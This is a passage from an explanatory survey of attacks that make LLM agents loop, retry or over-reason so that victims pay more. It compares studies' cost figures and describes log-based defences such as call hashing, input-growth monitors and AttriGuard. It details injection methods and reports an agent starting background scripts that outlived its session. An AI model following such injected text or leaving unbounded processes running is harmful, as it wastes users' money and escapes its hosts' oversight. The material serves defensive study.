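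The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 real-world questions that an agent answers by doing things like browsing the web and reading files. The researchers chose 60 of these questions, wrote a text for each combination of task and strategy, and ran each combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. They did this with eight models.

On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal. The average for each strategy ranged from 1.99 times for circular prerequisites to 2.71 times for praise. Results varied more between models than between strategies, and a model could resist one strategy but not another. Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly fewer steps than usual when the text set up circular prerequisites (0.89 times as many), but 2.80 times as many when the text imitated an official directive.

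In the second part of the study, the researchers built an automated attacker, also called LoopTrap. It uses a few trial questions to learn how the target model tends to respond, has a language model write a text for the particular task, and revises that text after failures. The table compares the two parts of the study. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the automated attacker at least doubled the number of steps.

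| Model | Fixed texts | Adapted texts | Tasks with steps doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 4.07 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 | 86.7% |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 | 71.8% |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.57 | 86.3% |

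GLM-5 resisted the fixed texts best in the full results, although one passage in the paper ranks Gemini 3 Pro first. Gemini 3 Pro also did well against the fixed texts, but it had the highest amplification against the adapted ones. A developer who tested it only on a standard list of texts would have badly underestimated its vulnerability. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between plain and disguised injections.

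The rise from 2.33 to 3.57 overstates the effect of adaptation, because the automated attacker had up to 20 rounds per task, with up to three attempts in each. Under the same budget, the best fixed strategy for each model reached 2.61 and at least doubled the steps on 71.7% of tasks. Adaptation also requires a copy of the agent to practise on, since LoopTrap uses the record of each failed run to plan the next attempt. An attacker who can email the office assistant but never sees what it does would get results closer to those of fixed text.

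On average, the runs Xu and colleagues report took two to four times as long as normal, although they describe the threat as unbounded execution. The highest amplification they report is 25 times, which would turn a question that normally takes six steps into one that takes 150, a large but finite amount of wasted work.

### Why tasks with checkable answers resisted better

The same strategy could work much better on one subject than another. Texts that imitated an official directive produced an amplification of 3.58 on technology questions but 1.68 on mathematics. Praise reached 3.71 on history but only 1.68 on science. Xu and colleagues attribute these differences to whether the agent can verify that it has finished. A demand for more checking gives the agent little to do once it has worked out a sum and checked it, but on a historical question it can always consult another source, so it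 has no obvious point at which to stop.

Every task in the study asked for a definite answer, so the differences between subjects probably depended on whether the agent could confirm its answer during the run. If so, the office assistant should be harder to delay when it pays an invoice than when it researches new suppliers, because it can look up the payment. General knowledge questions do not fit this explanation. They were among the more resistant to delay, even though an agent can keep looking for sources. Each subject also had only eight to ten questions, so one or two unusual ones could shift its average.

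### What simulated tools leave open

The researchers generated tool returns to suit each task instead of letting any agent in these tests use the real web, partly to keep dead links, login pages and rate limits from obscuring the effect of the attack. They argue that this is acceptable because they were counting steps, not judging whether the answers were right.

One of their examples suggests that the simulation may have affected the number of steps too. They asked GPT-4o which two countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, have the capitals farthest apart. With a fixed text it took seven steps, one more than normal. With an adapted text it took 24, most of them spent looking for a table of distances on pages that did not contain one. On the real web, the agent might have found such a table straight away, or met a series of error pages and given up. Both runs ended with Indonesia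 and the Philippines, which is wrong because Jakarta is farther from Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, than from Manila.

The bias could therefore go either way. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the exact ratios, since all eight worked in the same simulated environment. Another limitation is that all the models except GLM-5, which dates from 2026, came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models and real tools. GLM-5, the newest of the eight, resisted the fixed texts best, which is mildly encouraging, but it is only one model, and the adapted texts still doubled its steps on 71.8% of tasks.

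### Invented stages and retries on real agent software

The closest test with real tools concerns an attack in which a tool withholds its genuine result until the last of a series of stages. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed the attack in a simulator in *Beyond Max Tokens*. They took ordinary MCP tools and changed only the text that the agent sees. Each stage requires a call with a long and useless input. If the call is acceptable, the tool returns a progress message and instructions for the next stage. Otherwise, it returns a repair message, which tells the agent to try the same stage again.

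The agent therefore gets the right answer in the end. On one of the two sets of test questions, Llama 3.3 70B went through the stages and answered correctly in 96.2% of cases, compared with 98.1% when the tools were not malicious. A user would see almost no difference in the answers but might notice the wait.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with real tools and real bills. They put the invented stages into a malicious skill and presented them as a check that a data provider requires. They wrote three versions of the skill, each demanding more work than the last. The table shows how much input text each model processed over the whole run, relative to an ordinary request.

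| Model | Lightest version | Middle version | Heaviest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.30 | 6.86 | 16.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.77 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.24 | 3.79 | 5.12 (no result) |

These ratios measure text, not steps, so they can't be compared with LoopTrap's, but they do show that newer models also went along with the invented stages. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon wrote a script to produce the long inputs, so the heavier versions made little difference to it, but it still had to go through the stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst in one respect, because its run on the heaviest version never produced the expected result after its context filled up and the host had to summarise it. The user would still have paid about five times the usual amount for that run.

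Retries seem to have mattered less than stages. *Clawdrain* gives call counts for two successful runs, one with DeepSeek and one with Gemini. These had six and nine more model calls, respectively, than the matching normal runs, and neither included a repair.

A skill can do this only after a user installs it, and its publisher is then in a much stronger position than someone who emails the office assistant. *Clawdrain* is therefore good evidence that recent models will work through a pointless procedure in an installed skill, but weak evidence that they would do so because of a sentence in an invoice.

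### Loops between tools and between agents

A loop can also involve several tools, none of which does anything odd by itself. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) test this as one of six attacks in *Persistent Billable State*. One tool's output suggests checking the result with another tool, and the second tool's output sends the agent back into the chain. They also cite earlier work in which MCP tools arranged in a cycle led agents to use up to 142 times as many tokens.

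One agent's output can also make another agent retry or fail to stop. In *Breaking Agents*, the attacker controlled one agent and used its output to attack others this way. The attack worked in 30% of cases between two Gmail agents and in 80% when the CSV agent passed results to a Gmail agent. The CSV agent had ignored every injection in its own files, so an agent that resists an attack may still pass it on.

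In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to cause loops among agents that ran continuously on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts and a shared chat server. Someone who was not the agents' owner made four requests through the chat. The test shows what an outsider can get an agent to do by asking directly, but it did not cover text hidden in a document.

An agent called Ash was asked to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. A second request was designed to keep it from stopping. It asked Ash to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring, so every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The scripts kept running on the owner's server after Ash's own run had ended, so a limit on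 the number of steps in a run would not have stopped them.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but corrected the mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation. The fourth attempt succeeded. The outsider told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and they did so for at least nine days. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model.

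The instruction had no end point, so neither agent was wrong about whether it had finished. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens in those nine days, roughly as many as a single question could use in the simulator Zhou and colleagues used. A loop that lasts for days may therefore do less damage than one that ends within minutes.

Agents under attack often stop by themselves, but not reliably. In *Persistent Billable State*, all nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 70B ended within two turns. In 11 runs of another attack on the same model, the standard deviation of total input, measured relative to the first call, was about three times the mean. With so few runs, one must have accounted for more than nine-tenths of the combined total for all 11. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents' stopping points vary too much for a host to rely on them as a limit.

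## How repeated tool calls turn into cost

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. An attack that doubles the number of steps usually more than doubles the bill, because the model rereads the whole context at every step and the context keeps growing.

### Why input grows faster than the number of calls

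After `read_file` returns the paper supplier's invoice, the invoice stays in the context until the run ends or the host removes it. The model processes it again at every later step, and the company pays for it each time. Some model providers store the conversation so that the host doesn't have to resend it, but the stored text can still count as input each time the model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula in *Persistent Billable State*, a September 2026 study of attacks that run up a victim's bill. Let $P$ be the number of tokens in the first input, $T$ the number in each tool return and $N$ the number of model calls. The first call processes $P$ tokens, the second $P + T$, the third $P + 2T$, and the $n$th $P + (n-1)T$. The total is

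$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[P + (n-1)T\bigr] = N \cdot P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

The first term covers the starting input, which the model reads $N$ times. The second covers the tool returns. The model reads the first return $N-1$ times, the second $N-2$ times, and so on, which adds up to $N(N-1)/2$ readings.

Suppose the starting input is 1,000 tokens and each tool call returns 800. A run of 3 calls processes 3 × 1,000 + 3 × 800 = 5,400 input tokens. A run of 30 calls processes 30 × 1,000 + 435 × 800 = 378,000. The second run has ten times as many calls but 70 times as much input. The formula leaves out the model's own output, which also goes back into the context, so the input in a real run would grow somewhat faster.

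The same arithmetic applies to shorter attacks. The office assistant normally needs five model calls to pay an invoice, which use 13,000 input tokens at these sizes. If a note in the invoice stretches the run to twelve calls, the total rises to 64,800, so 2.4 times as many calls use about 5 times as many input tokens.

The cost of a long legitimate task grows in the same way, so growth alone is not a sign of an attack. An attacker can increase the cost by getting the agent to continue, which raises $N$, or by returning a lot of text, which raises $T$. Getting the model to write more adds a separate charge for output.

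### How caching and compression change the bill

Many providers offer prompt caching. They store the processed form of recent input and charge less when the next input begins with the same text. In the prices Zhang and colleagues used, Mistral charged $0.15 per million tokens for new input to its Small 4 model and $0.015 for cached input. Groq, which runs open models for customers, charged $0.15 for new input and $0.075 for cached input to one of OpenAI's open models.

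At Mistral's prices, perfect caching would make the 30-call example cost as much as about 59,600 new tokens, a saving of 84%. But the number of cached tokens still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, because caching doesn't reduce the number of rereadings.

Actual savings also depend on how much of the input comes from the cache. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 sessions with each provider. On Mistral, 57.9% of the input came from the cache and the total cost fell by 50.2%. On Groq, only 2.0% came from the cache and the cost fell by 0.9%.

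A host can also shorten the history. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 ordinary-looking tasks of each of two kinds, with both providers:

- Keep every tool return in full.
- Drop each earlier return and leave only a marker saying where it came from.
- Compress each earlier return into a short list of facts, which fixed code produces without another model call.

In the first kind of task, each return repeated the facts collected so far and added filler. On Mistral, keeping everything cost 35.9% more than dropping and 30.0% more than compressing. On Groq, it cost 22.3% and 21.2% more, respectively. These differences are small compared with the growth in the formula, probably because the sessions were short. The median saving was about a hundredth of a cent.

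The second kind of task required a different record from each step. With dropped history, the agent completed 2 of 12 tasks with each provider. With compressed history, it completed 10 with one and 11 with the other, and with full history, at least 10 with each. Dropping old returns saved money with both providers but usually made the agent fail when a task needed an earlier record. The office assistant would have the same trouble if its host removed the invoice before the model filled in the payment.

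Compression worked well here, but the code has to keep the right facts, which is easier with tidy records than with a supplier's letter in an unfamiliar layout.

### Denial of wallet

A denial-of-wallet attack makes a victim pay for work that the attacker triggers cheaply. The term comes from serverless computing, where customers pay a cloud company each time a program runs. In the version Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker controls what one of the agent's tools returns and needs no access to the victim's account. The attack can use up any budget the victim has set before the agent finishes the real task, and without a budget the spending continues until the agent stops.

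The researchers ran 243 sessions on models from six families, some with a malicious tool and some with an honest one. For each session they calculated what they call the cost amplification factor:

$$\text{CAF} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i}{p_1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of input tokens at call $i$. Despite its name, the factor measures the amount of text rather than money. It compares a session with its own first call, not with the same task run without an attack.

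The highest factor was 14,293, on Mistral Large. It came from the simplest of the study's six attacks, in which the tool returns a block of padding and a suggestion to make another call. The table compares that attack with honest sessions.

| Model | Honest sessions, median | Simplest attack, median | Simplest attack, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 | 193 |
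| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 3,602 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 1,461 |

These numbers are so large partly because each session opened with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, whereas a commercial agent usually starts with lengthy standing instructions. In the 30-call example above, the factor is 378,000 / 1,000 = 378. If the starting input were 50 tokens instead of 1,000, the total would fall slightly, to 349,500, but the factor would rise to 6,990.

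Honest sessions show the same effect, since five of the six models had medians between 24 and 55 without any attack. The worst attack was about 600 times as large as the median honest session on Mistral Large, assuming that their first inputs were similar. That increase is still serious, but it is much smaller than 14,293.

Llama's figures are low because it stopped early. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the factor rose with the average number of turns (correlation 0.79).

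#### What the sessions cost in dollars

Zhang and colleagues had list prices for 78 sessions, 69 with an attack and nine without. They calculated the cost of each session by multiplying the input and output tokens of every call by those prices and adding up the results. The most expensive session with an attack cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive session without one, which cost $0.025. The median attack session cost $0.715, and 51 of the 69 cost more than $0.10.

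The comparison includes only nine honest sessions, and the prices omit caching discounts. The dollar figures still measure the damage better than the amplification factor does, because a tiny first input cannot inflate them. For most companies, one session is probably a nuisance and the danger is probably in repeated sessions, since a thousand like the worst one would cost $3,400.

In a further test of 40 sessions, each with four turns and four tool calls, the attack sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest ones. These attacks therefore made little difference to the bill when the number of calls was equal. Most of the extra cost in the main experiment probably came from agents carrying on longer than their tasks required.

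### Counting output, real requests and tool calls

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens, which are the tokens the model writes. Most of these are the long inputs that their malicious tool requires at each invented stage. The most often quoted result, a cost 658 times as high as normal, comes from Mistral Large on one set of test questions, where average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The agent still reached the right answer through the malicious tool in 78.2% of cases, compared with 83.8% through the benign one.

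Mistral Large's ratio is high largely because it normally generated only 87 tokens. Under attack, it generated fewer tokens on these questions than any of the other five models. Seed 32B, an open model from ByteDance, generated the most, at 90,298, but its ratio was only 95 because it normally generated 950. Mistral Large generated about a third fewer tokens under attack than Seed 32B, so choosing between them by ratio would give the false impression that Mistral Large was by far the more expensive under attack.

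Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, so they could measure effects that do not appear on a bill for tokens. Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. The text being processed filled between 35% and 74% of the graphics processor memory set aside for it, compared with less than 1% normally. Other users' ordinary requests on the same machines ran at about half their usual speed. A company that hosts its own model might therefore first notice such an attack when its service slows down.

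#### A real assistant with a long starting input

*Clawdrain* reports that this attack on OpenClaw raised total input to between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of an ordinary request. The paper also calculates the cost from July 2026 list prices.

| Model | Ordinary request | Heaviest version of the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 |
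| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 |

Gemini has the highest ratio, but the attack added less to its bill (27 cents) than to Claude's (82 cents). All these costs are upper bounds, because the researchers charged cached input at the full price, and more than 90% of the input in the attack runs came from the cache.

The ratios are much smaller than in the other two studies partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request is already large. The software puts the instructions of every active skill into each call, along with its own standing instructions and tool descriptions, so an ordinary request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The assistant is therefore expensive to run even without an attack, and measuring an attack as a ratio makes it look mild.

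#### When a customer runs up the provider's bill

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the attacker is a customer. An online business service charges a flat subscription and pays for its agent's model calls. The customer adds a tool that reports whether a background job, such as an update to the staff directory, has finished. The customer then asks the agent to do an ordinary task and make sure the job has finished before stopping. If changes to the directory keep arriving, the tool correctly reports each time that the job is unfinished, and the agent keeps checking.

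The researchers simulated the unfinished job and tried the attack on four models from 2026. Depending on the benchmark, they counted tool calls, requests to other software or elapsed time. The largest increase was 93.88-fold, when Claude Sonnet 5's requests rose from 29 to about 2,720 on a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. On a benchmark of IT support tasks, the same model's tool calls rose only from 6 to 16. The agents still completed the original tasks, according to the benchmarks' checks.

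Several results depend on the step limit the researchers set. Qwen3.8-27B normally created a chat channel in 5 calls and used 200 under attack, a ratio of 40. But the test stopped at 200 steps, so the ratio reflects the limit as much as the model's behaviour. The main results also come from selected tasks, and for some of these tasks the researchers report the largest count they recorded instead of an average.

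In a smaller comparison with a limit of 40 turns, the number of calls rose by a factor of 7 to 10, and the total number of tokens by a median factor of 8.7. A status report is short, so $T$ is small and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls, not to its square. When Yu and colleagues counted reused text only once, the estimated increase was 1.62-fold. They caution that neither figure shows what a user would be billed.

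### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

The headline figures from these four studies divide different quantities by different baselines.

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | Input tokens in the session | The session's own first input | 14,293 |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens per question | Output with an honest tool | 658 |
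| *OverServe* | Tool calls, software requests or time | The original task without the added tool and request | 93.88 |
| *Clawdrain* | Input tokens in the run | An ordinary request | 16.4 |

A single attack could score very differently on these scales. Suppose an honest run takes 3 calls and the attack stretches it to 30, with the same starting input and tool returns as in the first example. The attack multiplies the number of calls by 10 and the total input by 70. The attacked run's total input is 378 times its starting input. With perfect caching at Mistral's prices, the attack multiplies the input charge by about 21. All four numbers are correct, so a study that reports 378 has not necessarily found a worse attack than one that reports 10.

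Prices can matter more than any of these ratios. The 378,000 tokens in that run would cost about 6 cents at Mistral Small 4's price for new input. The current version of *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of $60 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, at which the same tokens would cost about $23. To estimate its risk, a company needs to know the extra cost per run at its own prices, including caching, and the number of runs an attacker could affect.

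### Using the agent to do someone else's work

In the attacks described so far, the victim loses money but the attacker gains nothing directly. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker gets the victim's agent to answer questions for them. A malicious tool adds an unrelated question to its normal result, and the agent answers it as though it were part of the job. The agent sends the answer to the attacker in its next call to the same tool, which then supplies the result the user needed.

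The researchers gave agents research and science questions as the users' tasks and multiple-choice exam questions as the attacker's. On average, the agents completed the attacker's task in 77.25% of attempts. The four models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

Each extra question generally used more than 6,000 tokens, on average 18.62% of what a normal request used. Only a small part of this went to writing the answer. Many of the tokens went to rereading the context, because the agent had to keep the user's whole task there while it worked on the attacker's question. An attacker who asked a model directly would not have to pay for that rereading, so the victim probably loses considerably more than the attacker saves. To profit, the attacker would need many victims or a very expensive model.

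Total token use did not always rise. On one set of tasks, the agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 78,106 tokens normally and 71,965 with the malicious tool. The researchers found that the extra question sometimes changed the steps the agent took to complete the user's task, and the new sequence could be shorter. Normal token use also varies so much from task to task that an extra 6,000 tokens can easily go unnoticed.

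*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) places this in a wider class called agent resource hijacking, which covers any valuable resource that an agent can use. For instance, the office assistant might refuse to tell a supplier the password for a paid credit-checking service, but still run a credit check at the company's expense because the supplier's email asked for one.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP attacks and defences, describes a more direct method. MCP's sampling feature lets a tool's server have the user's model generate text. While the tool is running, a malicious server can use this feature to do its own work at the user's expense.

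### Extra reasoning within a single call

An attacker can also raise the cost without adding steps. Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, and providers charge for this text as output even when they hide it from the user. Kumar and colleagues placed irrelevant puzzles in web pages and other material that a model would consult. The model worked through the puzzle, then answered the user's question as usual.

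In one example, a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 reasoning tokens to answer that nobody has. With a puzzle in the page, it used 10,624, and the answer was still right. On three sets of questions, the attack increased reasoning by factors of 13, 46 and 12. The figures for coding agents are less clear. The abstract gives a maximum increase of 17 times and the introduction gives 12.7, but one worked example shows 45.

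Because all the extra text belongs to one call, the provider's limit on the length of a single response also limits the cost. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this attack in their simulator, where the limit was 16,384 tokens. Average output never went above 13,053 tokens. Their own attack, spread over several calls, averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens.

Reasoning tokens, however, are billed as output. At Mistral Small 4's prices, 10,000 extra reasoning tokens cost as much as 40,000 tokens of new input. Caching does not reduce that charge, because the discount applies only to input. Where users pay a flat fee, the company running the service bears the cost, and the user sees only a correct answer that took longer to arrive.

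## What an injected agent's behaviour looks like in the logs

A host that records each step of an agent's run can look for the effects of injected text during the run or afterwards. How much it can find depends on what it records.

| Sign | Example from the office assistant | What the host has to record |
|---|---|---|
| A call unrelated to the task | `read_file` opens the payroll during an invoice payment | The user's request, alongside every call |
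| An argument that first appeared in untrusted text | The account number in `pay_invoice` matches a line in a stranger's email | Full arguments and full tool returns, with the source of each |
| A new destination or permission | A payment goes to an account the company has never used | Recipients, accounts, files and permissions from earlier runs |
| Repeated identical calls | `read_file` opens the same invoice five times | The tool name and arguments of each call, in order |
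| A rising number of calls | A job that normally takes five model calls takes twelve | Calls per run, by type of task |
| Abrupt growth of the input | The input grows by 15,000 tokens after one tool return | Input tokens at every model call |

Counts of calls and tokens take little space to store and reveal little about anyone. Tracing a tool call's argument to its origin requires logging the full text of emails and documents, so the log will contain copies of the company's confidential files and need the same protection. An MCP request has no field for the origin of a value, so the host has to search earlier tool returns for the value. This works for an account number the model copied exactly, but may miss something it reworded or calculated.

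Totals for a whole run don't show growth between steps. Of the 80 saved files from the experiments in *Persistent Billable State*, 28 contained only summaries, so Zhang and colleagues could not replay those runs against their defences. Token counts can also reveal costs that a list of tool calls would miss, because, according to *Clawdrain*, an agent's costs can grow while its tool calls look normal.

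### When the sequence of calls looks normal

Some attacks change only the arguments of tool calls that the task needs anyway. He et al. consider these harder to stop than attacks that need an extra tool, because restricting the agent's tools does not help when the attacker needs the same ones as the user.

For example, if a forged email lists a new account number for the paper supplier, the assistant makes its usual calls in the usual order, and the log differs from a normal run's log in little more than that number. Account numbers on genuine invoices also come from untrusted text, so that origin doesn't distinguish the forged one.

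The company has never paid this account before, which is a better clue, although real suppliers also change banks. Checking the account against an independent record would catch the fraud even if nothing in the log looked suspicious.

### Catching repetition with call hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change almost always gives a different one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, uses hashes to detect when it is stuck.

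Before running a tool call, the host adds a hash of the tool's name and arguments to a list of the 20 most recent hashes. If any hash appears at least three times in the list, the host skips the call and adds a warning to the context that suggests a different approach. If the same call comes up again, the host stops and asks the user whether to allow it or break the loop. Permission covers one more call before the check applies again. Bui included the second stage because a model can ignore a warning but cannot bypass a halt in the software that runs its calls.

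The three calls do not have to be consecutive. If the office assistant opened the same invoice at its second, ninth and seventeenth calls, the host would still detect the repetition. But because the hash includes the arguments, the host detects only exact repeats. Two searches for the same receipt with slightly different wording count as different calls.

OpenDev's developers added this check because of ordinary malfunctions, such as agents that kept trying to read a file that did not exist. An older limit on the total number of steps took much longer to trigger, and an older counter of consecutive reads did not distinguish rereading one file from reading several.

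### Measuring abrupt growth of the input

Zhang and colleagues built a monitor for sudden growth in what the model has to read. Let $p_t$ be the number of input tokens at model call $t$, and let $\Delta p_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$ be the growth since the previous call. The rule amounts to a single threshold, which depends on a fixed limit $a$, a minimum $m$ and a multiple $r$ of the first input, $p_1$. The monitor raises an alarm when

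$$\Delta p_t > \min\bigl(a,\ \max(m,\ r\,p_1)\bigr)$$

In the moderate setting, $a$ is 10,000 tokens, $m$ is 2,000 tokens and $r$ is 3. An alarm therefore requires growth of more than 10,000 tokens in one step, or growth of more than 2,000 tokens that is also more than three times the first input.

If an agent starts with 1,000 tokens, the threshold is 3,000, well above ordinary tool returns of 800 tokens. If it starts with more than about 3,300 tokens, the threshold is always 10,000. Agents with lengthy standing instructions usually start above 3,300 tokens, so the size of their first input doesn't affect the threshold.

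When the researchers replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, input growth was the first signal to trigger their defences in 40 of them. They also ran 210 harmless scenarios on each of five models, and the monitor raised false alarms in two of the 1,050 sessions (0.19%). Those two sessions began with very small inputs, so ordinary growth looked large by comparison.

Treating every first input as at least 768 tokens long removed both false alarms. It also raised the average share of an attack that got through before the monitor stopped it, from 4.13% to 5.05%. The researchers tried this change after seeing the errors, so its perfect score on the same sessions is weak evidence, and they kept the original rule.

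The harmless sessions were also short, averaging just over three turns, and 66 of them had only one turn and so could not show growth. The monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer session. The office assistant could also trigger the monitor by opening a long contract, which can easily add more than 10,000 tokens in one step.

### Testing whether a call would have happened anyway

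AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues developed, tests what caused a tool call. It checks whether the agent would still make the call if the untrusted text had less influence over it. The test runs at every step where the agent proposes a call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call from its normal context, and the host holds the call back.
2. A second language model rewrites the tool returns, keeping the facts but weakening wording that could direct the agent. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and turns anything addressed to the reader into a report of what the text states.
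3. The agent's model receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten returns, and proposes its next calls again.
4. If the new proposal includes the same tool with the same arguments, the host runs the original call. If the tool is missing, the host blocks the call. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

Step 3 keeps the earlier actions the same because separate runs of an agent soon diverge by chance, so a difference between them would reveal little about the untrusted text.

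Suppose a supplier's email contains an instruction for the office assistant to send a price list to a stranger. In the rewritten version, the instruction becomes a statement that somebody wants the list sent. The second proposal should then omit the call to send the list but should still include the invoice payment, because the employee asked for it.

The researchers define the influence they want to measure as the control effect of the tool returns on a call $c$ at step $t$:

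$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the model makes the call in its actual context, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability when the tool returns still supply facts but no longer steer the model. Using natural logarithms, the control effect would be about 0.05 if the probability of the invoice payment fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and about 4.5 if the probability of the email to the stranger fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Model providers often do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call appears in one new proposal.

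#### How well the test works

In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0%. The tests used 882 attack cases from AgentDojo, with four fixed styles of attack and four models. Without a defence, the average rate was 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% with Llama 3.3 70B. When attackers could study the defence and try 200 times per case, they succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini (6.56%) and 6 of 61 with Llama (9.84%).

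With AttriGuard, Gemini completed more of its ordinary tasks than without it (67.4% compared with 57.6%), while Llama completed fewer (54.4% compared with 59.8%). Llama's completion rate fell most on the travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 tool calls. The researchers think Llama's proposals vary more over long runs, so harmless calls sometimes fail AttriGuard's test. AttriGuard also used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long, and this overhead applies to every run, whether or not there is an attack.

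The test is probably weaker against forged facts. The rewriting keeps the content of the tool returns, so a false account number could appear in both proposals, and the payment would pass the test. AttriGuard is better suited to detecting whether outside text caused an action than to checking whether the facts behind the action are true.

### Innocent runs that show the same signs

An agent with a broken tool can behave much like an agent under attack. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faulty tools and no attacker. They studied problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects and reproduced the same kinds of fault using a program placed between agents and their tools. Some calls returned errors or wrong values, and others were slow or never returned. They ran every combination of two open models, three agent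 frameworks (software for building and running agents) and 25 tasks three times with faults, for 450 runs.

After a call failed because of an ordinary fault, the agents switched to a different tool 57% of the time, retried the same one 21% of the time and stopped calling tools 22% of the time. An unexpected change of tool might therefore look like the work of an attacker when it is only a response to a fault.

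In 38 of the 450 runs, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest chain was 12 calls. In another of these runs, the agent made 52 tool calls in total and used 107,849 tokens. In the reasoning that one framework recorded, the researchers found that agents often attributed the failure to a wrong parameter and tried again with a small change. Call hashing would miss these retries because the calls differ, so it would flag only some of the 38 runs.

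These figures describe agents whose tools are failing, so they overstate how often the same patterns would appear in normal use. The researchers also based the faults on public problem reports, which over-represent persistent faults compared with brief ones.

The number of calls was more stable. Within each framework, faults made no statistically significant difference to the average. But the averages differed between frameworks, at 8.3, 2.5 and 1.9 calls per run on the same tasks with faults present. A company that changes its agent software would therefore need to measure its normal call count again before treating a high count as suspicious.

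#### Token growth without an attacker

Failed calls can also make the input grow quickly, because the host resends the accumulated history with each attempt. Ding, Zhu and Liu (*Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, 2025) found that loops of failed calls could cause runaway token growth. They recommend software that detects such loops and stops or restarts the task.

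In their experiments from May 2025, simple jobs such as looking up the time used almost the same number of tokens on every run, while web-browsing tasks varied widely. The exact token counts are old, but the difference probably still matters. An unusually large count is therefore better evidence of trouble in a simple job than in web research.

An agent waiting for a long job can also look suspicious, because it may repeatedly make the same tool call with the same arguments to check whether the job has finished. In a simulation in *The Agent Board* (2026), these checks used an average of 273 tokens for a ten-minute job but 152,025 for a 24-hour job. Call hashing would raise an alarm at the third check, even though the agent was doing what its user wanted.

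Some agents repeat themselves by design. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, which by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. That makes 48 similar rounds a day, so a monitor has to account for the schedule before treating repetition as a warning.

#### Loops that barely show

The nine-day conversation between two agents in *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, could easily have escaped notice. It used fewer than 300 tokens an hour on average. The agents were exchanging thoughts and new questions, so their calls were unlikely to be identical, and the input probably never jumped by thousands of tokens at once. A limit on how long a conversation can run would have been more likely to catch it than either monitor.

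The background scripts that the agent Ash left running were even harder to see, because a log of only model and tool calls would have ended before the scripts did. To find them, the host would also have to record which programs an agent starts and whether they have stopped.

The researchers set up these loops deliberately, but the agents were carrying out plain requests that an owner could have made for a good reason. Someone reading only the log could not tell whether the owner wanted the activity.

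### Why a correct final answer proves little

A correct result does not rule out an attack. The office assistant can pay the right invoice and also send money to a stranger, or take pointless steps before paying the invoice.

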